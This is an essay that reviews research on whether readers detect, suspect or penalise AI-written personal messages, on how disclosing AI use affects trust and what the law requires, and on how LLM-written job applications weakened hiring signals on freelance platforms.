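- Readers may prefer to think well of people they know. On average, participants guessed that 42% of Americans had used AI to write or edit a message to someone, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues.

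The second and third explanations could explain why participants still thought well of Alex after a reminder about AI, but not why the reminder changed the ratings at all. A reader who had already thought of AI and decided to give Alex the benefit of the doubt would have learned nothing from the reminder. The third explanation also predicts more generosity toward friends and colleagues than toward strangers, yet the implied probability of AI use averaged 19% both for the two emails from people the reader knew and for the two from strangers. This is a weak test because each email had only about 40 readers per group, but simple inattention still seems the best explanation.

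Participants who had just read a description of chatbots could probably guess what the study was about, so some may have rated Alex lower because they thought the researchers expected it. When participants described Alex in their own words, before giving any ratings, the uncertain group was not significantly less positive than the group that knew nothing.

### What sets off suspicion

Suspicion seems to depend on whether readers think other senders are using AI. In *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments on Airbnb host profiles. Participants distrusted hosts whose profiles were labeled as AI-written or seemed to be, but only if they thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers named this the "Replicant Effect".

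Signalling theory could explain why the mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles matters. Using AI sets a host apart only when other hosts write their own profiles. By this logic, the penalty for using AI would shrink if almost everyone used it.

Zhu and Molnar's uninformed participants don't seem to have suspected AI, even though most people's inboxes now mix AI-written and human-written messages. The effect depends on what readers believe while they are reading. Participants who knew that a chatbot had written Alex's email rated Alex much lower, despite seeing only that email. By November 2024, they were presumably comparing Alex with everyone they knew who still wrote their own emails.

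A reminder about AI can also damage later messages. Cao and Li tested this in *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity*, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in October 2026. According to Lee, the participants were mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24. In one experiment, 546 of them played an instructor on an educational platform receiving a student's apology. In the other, 561 played a teacher receiving a thank-you letter. The message contained a clear sign of AI involvement, an ambiguous sign or none. These signs explained about 14% of the variation in how sincere the apology seemed and about 9% for the thank-you letter, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment.

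Participants who watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message, even though it contained no sign of AI. This suspicion made the message seem less sincere and, in the gratitude experiment, made participants less willing to return the kindness.

This spread of suspicion can be rational. Someone who has just learned that people often use AI in conversation should think it a little more likely that AI wrote the next message. But a person who wrote that message themselves loses credit through no fault of their own.

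It is also unclear how long the suspicion lasts. The video resembled the news stories about AI that most people see regularly. Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't suspect Alex even after two years of such stories, so the effect of a reminder may wear off quickly. Playing a teacher in an online study is also very different from hearing from a student you have taught for a year.

Some readers become suspicious without prompting, as a few participants did in the research by Rubin, Perry and colleagues. Amazon customers sometimes complain in reviews that AI wrote the book they bought, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) collects such complaints about books on AI and machine learning. The paper does not establish whether these customers recognized AI writing or only thought they did. They are also unusual readers because they know a lot about AI and have paid for the text.

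### Doubting people in general but trusting a particular message

People who trust the message in front of them may still believe that other people use AI very often. The news story *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI in communication much more than they would themselves. Purcell, Dong and colleagues had released those results in 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's launch, in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*.

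Purcell and colleagues surveyed representative samples of 477 adults in Britain and 765 in the United States about tools that alter a person's text, voice or video image. Americans asked about other people rated the likelihood of using such tools at 71 out of 100 on average, while those asked about themselves rated it at 40. British participants answered both questions, averaging 3.73 out of 5 for others and 2.80 for themselves.

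Participants also expected others to be less principled, caring less about whether a tool was acceptable when deciding to use it. When Americans rated a tool one point more acceptable, they rated themselves 0.78 points more likely to use it, but other people only 0.34 points more likely.

Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use AI. They reason that in a representative sample, the average estimate of one's own use should match the average estimate of others' use, because the participants represent those others. But participants may have understated their own future use, especially if they were embarrassed by it. They may also have taken "How likely are others to use such technology?" to mean whether anyone would. The researchers did not compare the answers with how much people actually used the tools.

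Zhu and Molnar did make this comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. The average guess was that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message, but 46% of participants had done so in the past two weeks. However, the participants were not a representative sample. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 20% had used AI to write an email, which makes 42% look too high, even allowing for people who only edit with AI. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether people overestimate or underestimate AI use.

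People who think that around four in ten Americans have used AI for messages still treated Alex's email as Alex's own work. These views are compatible for several reasons. A survey question about AI brings it to mind, but someone reading a thank-you note is thinking about the friend and the favor. People also think their friends use AI less than the public does. And someone who uses AI may use it only for the occasional difficult email, so even a reader who thinks most people use AI can reasonably believe that a person wrote a particular message.

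### Can readers tell when they try?

Most readers who suspect that AI wrote a text can't confirm it by reading closely. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, from human ones. They were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. Training people to recognize the output of GPT-3, an older model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%. With poems, readers did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%, and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

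Professional experience doesn't reliably help readers recognize AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones. In another study it covers, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI's answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions from experts' answers. Eight spine surgery faculty and fellows also could not tell AI-written personal statements for fellowships from human-written ones.

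People are better at recognizing AI writing in some tasks. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or an LLM had written each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

An LLM can also make its writing harder to recognize if someone asks it to. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) had 530 people and GPT-4 write advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. In some conditions, the writers were asked only for advice. In others, they were also told that readers would later guess whether the text was AI-generated, and that the goal was to seem human. Another 428 people then rated ten texts each, on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

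Kleinberg and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated the two sources using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen human text scores as more human than a randomly chosen AI text. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The result was 0.83 with the plain instructions and 0.62 with the instructions to seem human, which made GPT-4's advice seem 39% more human but people's advice less than 3% more human. An individual reader would do worse than 0.83 or 0.62 suggests, because the researchers averaged the ratings of three or four readers for each text.

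The difference matters for personal messages because a sender who wants to hide the use of AI can ask it for something that sounds natural, while a sincere writer apparently has no equivalent way to sound more human. Warmth doesn't reveal the use of AI either. In a later experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues found that LLMs could write text that seemed empathic but not human, or human but not empathic.

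A few readers are very good at detecting AI writing. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who regularly used LLMs for writing judged 300 nonfiction articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. They still recognized AI text when it had been paraphrased or when the AI had been told to write like a human. They pointed to specific features of the text to explain their decisions, so they seem to have had a real skill.

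This is hard to reconcile with Zhu and Molnar's experiments, where heavy AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else, unless being able to spot AI writing is different from thinking to look for it. The five experts knew their task was to find AI writing, and they had whole articles to work with. Someone equally skilled may never wonder whether AI wrote a short note from their sister. This skill protects readers only if something has already made them suspicious.

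### Who pays for each mistake?

Readers can credit a sender with words that AI wrote, or suspect AI when the sender wrote every word. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, and the two kinds harm different people.

Suppose AI wrote 20 out of 100 messages, and a reader is as good at detection as the lecturers. A reader who trusts every message makes 20 mistakes. A reader who relies on personal judgment spots about 11 of the 20 AI-written messages and misses 9, but also wrongly doubts 36% of the 80 human-written messages, or about 29. That makes roughly 37 mistakes instead of 20, and seven in ten of the reader's suspicions are wrong.

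AI must write more than about 39% of messages before a reader with these abilities would make fewer mistakes by judging each one than by trusting them all. If wrongly doubting someone is twice as bad as being fooled, the threshold rises to about 56%. The lecturers read academic prose, not apologies, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that readers who never think about AI may make fewer mistakes than readers who try to catch it, at least while people write most personal messages.

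How much a fooled reader loses depends on the sender. If a caring friend used an LLM because they couldn't find the right words, the reader overestimates the friend's eloquence or effort but is right about the friend's feelings. The reader loses much more if the sender is like the exploitative offenders in Ohtsubo and Watanabe's model, who have the most to gain from an AI-written apology that nobody suspects.

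Suspicion can hurt writers who did nothing wrong, and Zhu and Molnar's scores give a rough idea of how much. The impression of a sincere Alex falls from 0.39 to −0.94 if a reader wrongly becomes certain that Alex used AI, and to 0.13 if the reader is merely unsure. The same uncertainty helps an Alex who did use AI, who gets 0.13 instead of −0.94. General doubt therefore hurts sincere writers a little and helps hidden users of AI much more, compared with what would happen if readers knew the truth.

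In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) study what happens to people suspected of using AI, whether or not they used it. In three experiments, participants read press releases supposedly written by freelancers, said whether they thought each freelancer had used AI, and rated the writing. They rated the writing lower when they suspected AI, and were less inclined to hire those freelancers. This could be partly because participants suspected AI when they already disliked the writing. In *A moral Turing test*, people likewise agreed less with judgments they believed AI had written, regardless of the true source.

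Readers may suspect some writers of using AI more than others. Kadoma and colleagues varied the freelancers' names and photographs, and found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women, and freelancers with East Asian names more than white ones. But they found no evidence that participants treated suspected freelancers from any group more harshly than those from another. The experiments also asked about AI outright, so they cannot show how often clients would think of it unprompted.

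The clues readers rely on are also unfair to some writers. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, earlier research found that people wrongly take rare words and grammatical problems as signs of AI. People writing in a second language may be more likely to produce both. A bereaved friend who receives an awkward letter from one of them could assume AI wrote it, when it is awkward because the writer struggled through it alone.

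Readers can't count on detection software to judge better than they do. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts how OpenAI released several detection tools, then withdrew them as accuracy problems and evidence of bias mounted. Two-thirds of American teachers still used such tools regularly, according to a 2024 survey it cites. When a teacher accuses a student, the student can at least respond with notes and drafts. But a friend who privately decides that a condolence letter came from ChatGPT will probably say nothing, and the writer will notice only that the friend has become a little more distant.

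Readers who misjudge whether AI wrote a message seldom find out. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people might judge messages more accurately after learning that someone they know had sent them an AI-written one. But Cao and Li's results suggest that once AI has been brought to people's attention, they also doubt the next message, whether or not AI wrote it.

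## Does disclosing AI use protect trust?

Senders who disclose that they used AI usually lose some trust compared with senders who say nothing and are never found out, but they lose less than senders whom someone else exposes. Someone who sends a friend an AI-written condolence letter without saying so can't control whether the friend finds out another way.

Readers seldom suspect AI unprompted, so senders who don't disclose it usually get full credit for the message. They are more likely to be found out by accident than through close reading. A sender might leave the chat open on a shared laptop, or two mourners might compare their letters and find the same phrases.

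### What disclosure costs

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, disclosing AI use lowered participants' trust in the person or firm. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when ads disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it fell by 20%.

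Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, a summary by the two researchers, adds that the loss was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but not among people who often used AI. Trust fell most when a third party revealed the AI use.

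Most of these experiments concern paid work, where clients may feel they aren't getting the skill they paid for. A later experiment comes somewhat closer to a personal message. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a coworker. Half learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading icon. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations.

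Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT also found his methods less typical, and found him less authentic and less committed to his job. Schilke and Reimann think people look harder at someone's commitment and sincerity when that person does something unusual. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. But Schilke and Reimann measured these judgments without varying them separately, so they can't show which came first.

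This experiment compares a director who discloses AI use with one whose readers have no reason to think of AI. It shows how much trust a sender loses by disclosing, relative to the best outcome of staying silent, in which readers never find out.

### Do readers want to know?

Readers mostly say that senders should disclose. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, asked people to read a message in favor of remote work from someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had used a tool such as ChatGPT to help refine it, or had left all of it to AI without any oversight. The main analysis covers the 547 people who could correctly say who had written it. Their average trust in JT, from 1 to 7, was:

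| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Asked afterwards about AI help in general, participants rated the importance of disclosing it at 5.40 out of 7. They expected disclosure to barely change how they viewed a text, averaging 4.17 on a scale where 4 meant no change. Sahebi and colleagues call the mismatch between these answers and the ratings of JT a "disclosure paradox". They worry that it rewards people who hide their own AI use but want others to disclose theirs.

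The mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because the general question was about somebody who had used AI for help, while the largest losses came when AI had written everything unsupervised. Participants' prediction was about right for work emails, where AI help lowered JT's rating by only 0.15 points, which was not a significant difference. They were wrong about the social media post, where it lowered the rating by 0.79 points. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people expect more personal expression on social media than at work, and presumably people expect even more in a condolence letter.

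Sahebi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the paradox instead of testing it directly. JT never disclosed anything to participants. The researchers disclosed the message's source themselves, so JT had no chance to earn credit for honesty.

Writers and readers also disagree about when disclosure is necessary. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, a 2026 vignette study, readers were more likely than writers to think it was. The gap was wider when the writer had used AI with little deliberate intent, because readers then saw more need for disclosure and writers saw less. Someone who accepts a chatbot's first draft without much thought may therefore be the least likely to think they need to disclose it.

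### Kind letters lose more than encyclopedia entries

How much disclosure hurts readers' opinion of the author also depends on the kind of text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) showed 261 Japanese participants six kinds of text, from encyclopedia entries to thank-you letters. Participants rated the author of each text. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of it, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the supposed AI sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. These percentages were fictitious, since GPT-4o had drafted every text.

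The larger the stated share of AI, the more the author's ratings fell. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for interpersonal texts, which were an email to a friend after a long time, a thank-you letter, and a letter encouraging a friend in the hospital. Compared with writers of descriptive texts, such as encyclopedia entries, their writers lost about half a point more per seven-point question on caring and a third of a point more on trustworthiness, but they lost less on competence, perhaps because people don't read such letters to judge how much the writer knows.

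Nakano and colleagues conclude that the losses were smaller when readers could still see human effort in the text. They base this on participants' comments and did not vary visible effort separately. Of the 103 comments that complained about a lack of effort or agency, 77 were about texts with a stated AI share of at least 50%. Of the 183 that found the AI's role appropriate or helpful, 125 were about texts with a share below 50%. Readers may have taken the unhighlighted sentences as evidence of human effort. But the number of sentences is a poor measure of effort, because a person can write nine sentences quickly and spend an hour on the tenth.

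Some readers wouldn't accept any AI help with certain letters. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology when AI had supposedly contributed only 10%. Another saw no value in a long AI-assisted letter to a friend in the hospital and wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice".

These losses were probably larger because participants formed an impression of the author before learning about the AI, and then had to revise it. That is more like finding out a week after reading a letter than seeing a note at the top. A sender who plans to disclose AI use might therefore do better to disclose it at the start, although Nakano and colleagues did not test the timing.

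### When does honesty pay?

For a sender who wants only to keep the reader's trust, the decision depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose a friend's trust in the sender would be 80 out of 100 if AI never came up, 65 if the sender disclosed it, and 40 if somebody else did. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability of exposure, a silent sender can expect an average trust of

80 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* = 80 − 40*p*.

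A sender who discloses gets 65 for certain. Disclosure is therefore better when 80 − 40*p* is below 65, which means a chance of exposure, *p*, above 37.5%. If the chance is 10%, the expected score for silence is 76, which is 11 points higher than for disclosure. If the chance is 60%, the expected score for silence is 56, which is 9 points lower.

The threshold is the loss from disclosing divided by the loss from exposure, here 15/40, or 37.5%. If exposure took away 20 points instead of 40, the threshold would rise to 75%. The finding that exposure lowers trust more than disclosure does implies only that the threshold is below 100%.

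Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosing AI use may be the better policy. A purely self-interested person sending a single letter to one friend would often have reason to disagree, because the chance of exposure is probably small. The advice is more convincing for people who use AI habitually. If each message has an independent 5% chance of exposing its sender, the chance of being exposed at least once in ten messages is about 40%, which is above the threshold in the example. The calculation leaves out the friend's interest in knowing the truth, which is a reason to disclose even when exposure is very unlikely.

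Teachers face a similar decision when they send personal feedback to a whole class. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) reports interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. One teacher expected parents who discovered AI-written messages to conclude that the school didn't care about their child. The student said that discovering undisclosed AI feedback would be a reason to seek help from someone else. Another teacher was willing to disclose AI use in assessment but not in welcome notes and personal remarks meant to show care, which are probably the messages where discovery would hurt most.

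Farooq and colleagues found that people used a disclosure to judge whether the teacher had reviewed the work. They recommend saying what the teacher checked and changed, because an AI label alone doesn't show that effort. This is sensible, but Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that it would at best reduce the loss of trust, since trust fell even when the disclosure mentioned human review.

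### Why silence doesn't give senders away

In the early 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument that people with good news will disclose it and that everybody else will then have to follow. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free. The seller with the best goods does so to get the best price. Buyers then infer that any silent seller has something worse, so the second-best seller also gains from disclosing, and so on. In the end only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers correctly infer that this seller's goods are the worst.

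If the argument applied to kind messages, people who wrote without AI would say so. People who had used it only for grammar would then say so too, so that readers wouldn't think AI had written everything. Readers could safely assume that anyone who said nothing had used AI to write the whole message.

The argument fails at the first step because readers can't check the claim "I wrote this myself", and an LLM can add it to any letter. The claim would have some value if readers could believe it. When Nakano and colleagues told participants that a text was 0% AI, many commented that they thought more highly of its author. But those participants got this information from the researchers, whereas the recipient of a letter has to rely on the sender.

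Zhu and Molnar found that readers also don't treat it as a bad sign when a writer doesn't mention AI. A writer who didn't use AI therefore gains nothing by saying so, and might make the reader wonder why the subject came up.

People who used only a little AI could gain from disclosing it if readers became more suspicious. Alex, the sender in Zhu and Molnar's experiment, scored 0.39 for writing alone and −0.94 for leaving everything to a chatbot. If readers would give Alex 0 for admitting to using AI for grammar, then by Zhu and Molnar's weighted average, staying silent would score less than 0 once readers thought there was more than a 29% chance that a chatbot had written everything. Even readers who had just been reminded about AI put the chance at only about 19%. If Alex had used AI for everything, admitting it would not help unless readers were already certain of it or exposure was likely.

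Readers of scientific papers may already suspect AI use, so disclosing it can increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers of research abstracts speculated about a text's origin when it carried no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy. Readers still rated abstracts written entirely by an LLM lowest for quality and trust, so disclosure helped most when a person had done much of the work.

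Concern for reputation may not fully explain who discloses AI use. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) models the decision for economics papers. An acknowledgment of AI use reveals who used it if the paper has one author, but not if it has several. Authors who feared for their reputations should therefore disclose more often when they write in teams, but in the data, solo authors disclosed more often than teams of any size. This is only weak evidence that people disclose for other reasons, because most of the information comes from about four sources, which may differ in how they record such statements.

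### Labels on factual texts

A label may matter less when readers want information and don't much care about the author's feelings. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports a German experiment by Laura König and colleagues. ChatGPT wrote short texts about diets, supplements or snacks, and a nutritional scientist checked them. Each of the 774 participants in the analysis read one text. Half of the texts carried a note saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written them, and the rest named no source.

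The label had no significant effect on how trustworthy, interesting or understandable the text seemed, or on whether participants intended to follow or share its advice. But only about 42% of the people who read a labeled text reported that it named a source, so the result is better evidence that readers overlook labels than that they don't care about AI. Participants who did notice the label were somewhat less willing to share the text, though people who notice labels may differ from those who don't.

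A label can also get lost when people pass information on. König and colleagues asked participants to summarize the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message mentioned AI as the source, although about half of the participants had read an unlabeled text and so had no label to mention.

People can miss even a plain statement about authorship. In an experiment by Sahebi and colleagues, about a fifth of the participants who were told that AI had written or helped write JT's message gave the wrong answer when asked who wrote it, and most of these said a human had. Only 4% of those told that JT had written it alone got the question wrong. Recipients may therefore miss a short disclosure at the bottom of an email.

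Noticing a label doesn't necessarily help readers judge a text. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 Chinese participants eight AI-written posts about food and health, four accurate and four false. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red warning that software had detected AI-generated content. On a five-point scale, the label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7. Participants found accurate posts about 0.8 points more credible than false ones when neither was labeled, but about equally credible when both were.

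Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem objective, because people assume a machine has no reason to lie, but made good explanations seem less expert. They did not test this explanation, and they used only eight posts. The participants were mostly young, educated people surveyed in 2024, in a country where attitudes to AI are relatively favorable, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Seeming objective would also do little for someone sending a condolence letter, because the reader wants to know how the sender feels.

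Disclosing AI use can make readers think less of a writer even when they trust a factual text just as much. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Irene Rae in which labeling a writer as an AI user didn't change readers' trust in the quality of the text, but made the writer seem less qualified and less hard-working. Readers can separate a nutrition guide from its writer fairly easily, but they can't do this with an apology because it mainly expresses the writer's regret.

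### What the law requires

Neither of two prominent disclosure laws, one European and one Californian, requires a private person to disclose that AI wrote a condolence letter. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains three duties that affect written messages:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide text generators must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.
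- Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

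The publishing duty falls on "deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A letter to a grieving friend also isn't published to inform the public. The company behind the LLM may have to mark the text, but the mark is meant for software and the friend wouldn't see it. A European university that sent an email like Peabody's would be acting professionally, but it could still avoid the duty if a staff member had reviewed the email and the university took editorial responsibility for it.

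California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must clearly tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. During long conversations, they must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. The law doesn't require someone who copies a chatbot's words into a letter to tell the recipient.

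Employers, universities and journals can set stricter rules. Schilke and Reimann warn that a disclosure rule without enforcement penalizes the people who obey it, since they lose trust while those who stay silent keep it. Authors can also comply without revealing much. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) points out that phrases such as "minimal editorial support" have no precise meaning. Schilke and Reimann recommend enforcing mandatory rules with tools such as AI detectors, but detectors make too many mistakes to be a fair basis for accusing anyone. Enforcing a rule for private letters would also require someone to inspect people's mail.

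## What happened in hiring when good application letters became cheap?

Tailored application letters lost much of their influence on employers once LLMs could write them, even when applicants hadn't used a job platform's AI tool. Hiring is a useful test of the theory because it has records that friendships lack. Tailoring a letter used to take effort, AI writing tools arrived on known dates, and online job platforms record whom employers chose and whether those people finished the work.

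Most of the evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs such as designing a website. Workers around the world apply with a short written proposal and a price. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. In April 2023, the platform added its own AI tool, which lets some paying members generate a proposal from the job description with one click. Employers can't see which applicants used it.

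### What a tailored proposal was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. To measure how much workers tailored their proposals, they had an LLM score proposals 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English.

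The job-specific answers counted double. A proposal got no points for these answers if it was almost identical to another one by the same worker. Galdin and Silbert scaled the total to run from 0 to 18, so a polished proposal that a worker pasted into every application could score only about 5.

Before ChatGPT, employers cared a lot about this score. Raising it by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting their price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149. Only the job-specific points mattered, since general quality had no significant effect.

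Employers seem to have been paying for evidence of effort. Workers who spent longer between opening a job post and applying wrote more tailored proposals, and the same was true when Galdin and Silbert compared applications from the same worker. Among workers who got jobs, those who had spent longer applying were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Accounting for this time reduced the link between tailoring and five-star completion by 41%. Workers spent only about a minute and a half per application on average, but even that small effort was informative to employers.

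The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months from late March 2024, when AI tools were well established.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helped as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of five-star completion for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 points | none |
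| Change in that chance when a worker spent twice as long applying | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

Workers who made an effort were still better workers, but their proposals no longer showed it. Proposals from the platform's AI tool scored 11.88 on average, and the more time a worker spent on one, the less tailored it tended to be. This is probably because the AI draft already matched the job post so closely that most edits made the match worse.

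Tailoring scores varied more after LLMs became available than before, so an attentive employer could still have picked out the tailored proposals. Employers gave tailoring less weight because it no longer predicted how well the worker would do.

Some of the change may have other causes. The average job attracted 63 applications in the later period, up from 29, so employers may have read each one less carefully. LLMs also changed coding work. But the link between tailoring and hiring began to weaken soon after ChatGPT's release and weakened further after the platform introduced its tool, as we would expect if letters becoming easier to write was responsible.

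### Who gains and who loses

Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market to estimate the effect of losing the signal alone. As in Spence's model, more capable workers find it easier to produce a good signal. They then simulated the same market with proposals that reveal nothing about workers' ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

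More able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs and so couldn't compete on price alone. Able workers with the highest costs did worst, and their chance of getting a job fell by 24%. Employers couldn't easily identify able workers by other means, because a worker's country, reputation and speed in applying explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Average wages fell by 5%. Employers came out very slightly ahead, because lower prices made up for getting less able workers.

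The simulation is an extreme case. Real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight in 2024, and they can look for other evidence, which employers in the model can't do. "Ability" in the model is an estimate based on the prices workers asked and the time they spent applying, not the result of a coding test.

### What employers relied on instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the launch of the platform's tool. They used data on 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, and measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job post. Because only certain membership plans included the tool, they could compare workers who gained access with workers who didn't. Access made letters more tailored, especially for workers whose earlier letters had been the most generic.

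Employers on the site often message a few applicants privately before choosing one. Cui and colleagues call such a message a callback. In their 2025 version, the link between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 51% after the launch. In their November 2026 revision, they put the fall at 52% and find that more closely tailored letters no longer had any positive link with job offers.

Workers wrote only 17% of letters with the tool, yet the link also weakened for the other 83%. Some of those presumably came from ChatGPT, but people must have written others themselves and received less credit than they would have a few months earlier. Signalling theory predicts this harm to honest senders when readers can't tell who used AI.

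Employers reacted within a month, and those who had recently hired for similar jobs reacted most. But Zhu and Molnar's readers still gave an AI-written email full credit two years after ChatGPT's release. Experienced employers had probably noticed that applicants in general were suddenly writing better letters, while someone who gets one thank-you note from a friend has nothing to compare it with.

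Employers relied more on applicants' track records. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22% in the revised analysis. The original version reported a 5% rise, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. An LLM can't give a worker a good track record, but when employers rely more on reputation, newcomers have a harder time getting a first job.

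*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) reports a different pattern on Upwork, a similar platform. In job categories more exposed to AI, the information in workers' profiles became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, and price became more useful. The two results may be compatible. A profile is mostly text, which AI can improve as easily as a letter, but AI can't rewrite a reputation score. Clients may also care less about a worker's own skills when AI can do part of the job.

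Employers can also ask for new evidence. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests, or paying someone to do the first tenth of a job before offering the rest.

Most workers sent the AI tool's draft letter with little or no editing. But when the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, according to Cui and colleagues. That is a large difference, because the average chance for an AI-assisted application was only about 0.44%.

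Editing may have helped by adding things the tool didn't know, such as how the worker would approach the task. It probably didn't make proposals match the job post more closely, since Galdin and Silbert found that AI-assisted proposals became less tailored as workers spent more time on them. Workers may also have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best, where they would have done better anyway. Comparing each worker only with themselves doesn't rule this out.

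### When AI makes differences clearer

AI doesn't have to make good and bad applicants harder to distinguish. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, treat the quality of an application as a sum:

Quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

The reader wants to know the applicant's expertise but sees only the sum of that expertise and the boost from AI. Whether AI helps or hinders the reader depends mainly on who gains more from it, experts or novices.

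Suppose that experts usually write letters worth 7 points and novices write letters worth 5. These numbers are invented.

- If AI adds 1 point for experts and 3 for novices, both write letters worth 8 and the reader can't tell them apart.
- If it adds 3 for experts and 1 for novices, the letters are worth 10 and 6, and the gap has doubled.
- If it adds nothing for experts and 5 for novices, the letters are worth 7 and 10. A reader who understands the situation can then infer that the plainer letter came from the expert.

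Cowgill and colleagues think the last case is unlikely in practice. They also show that AI can make the two groups harder to tell apart when it helps both equally on average, because some people in each group gain more than others and the reader can't see who they are.

In a 2023 test of the theory, 343 people wrote job applications or pitches for a new business. Each person wrote for one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite the text. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience each read eight of the texts, knowing which had involved ChatGPT, and estimated how likely the writer was to have experience in the field.

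ChatGPT made the texts better and more alike, but it also increased readers' errors by 4–9%. Readers were aware of this. On average, they gave writers a 45% chance of being experts with or without ChatGPT. But with ChatGPT, they were less certain about individual writers and would have paid about $2 more for a background check or market research.

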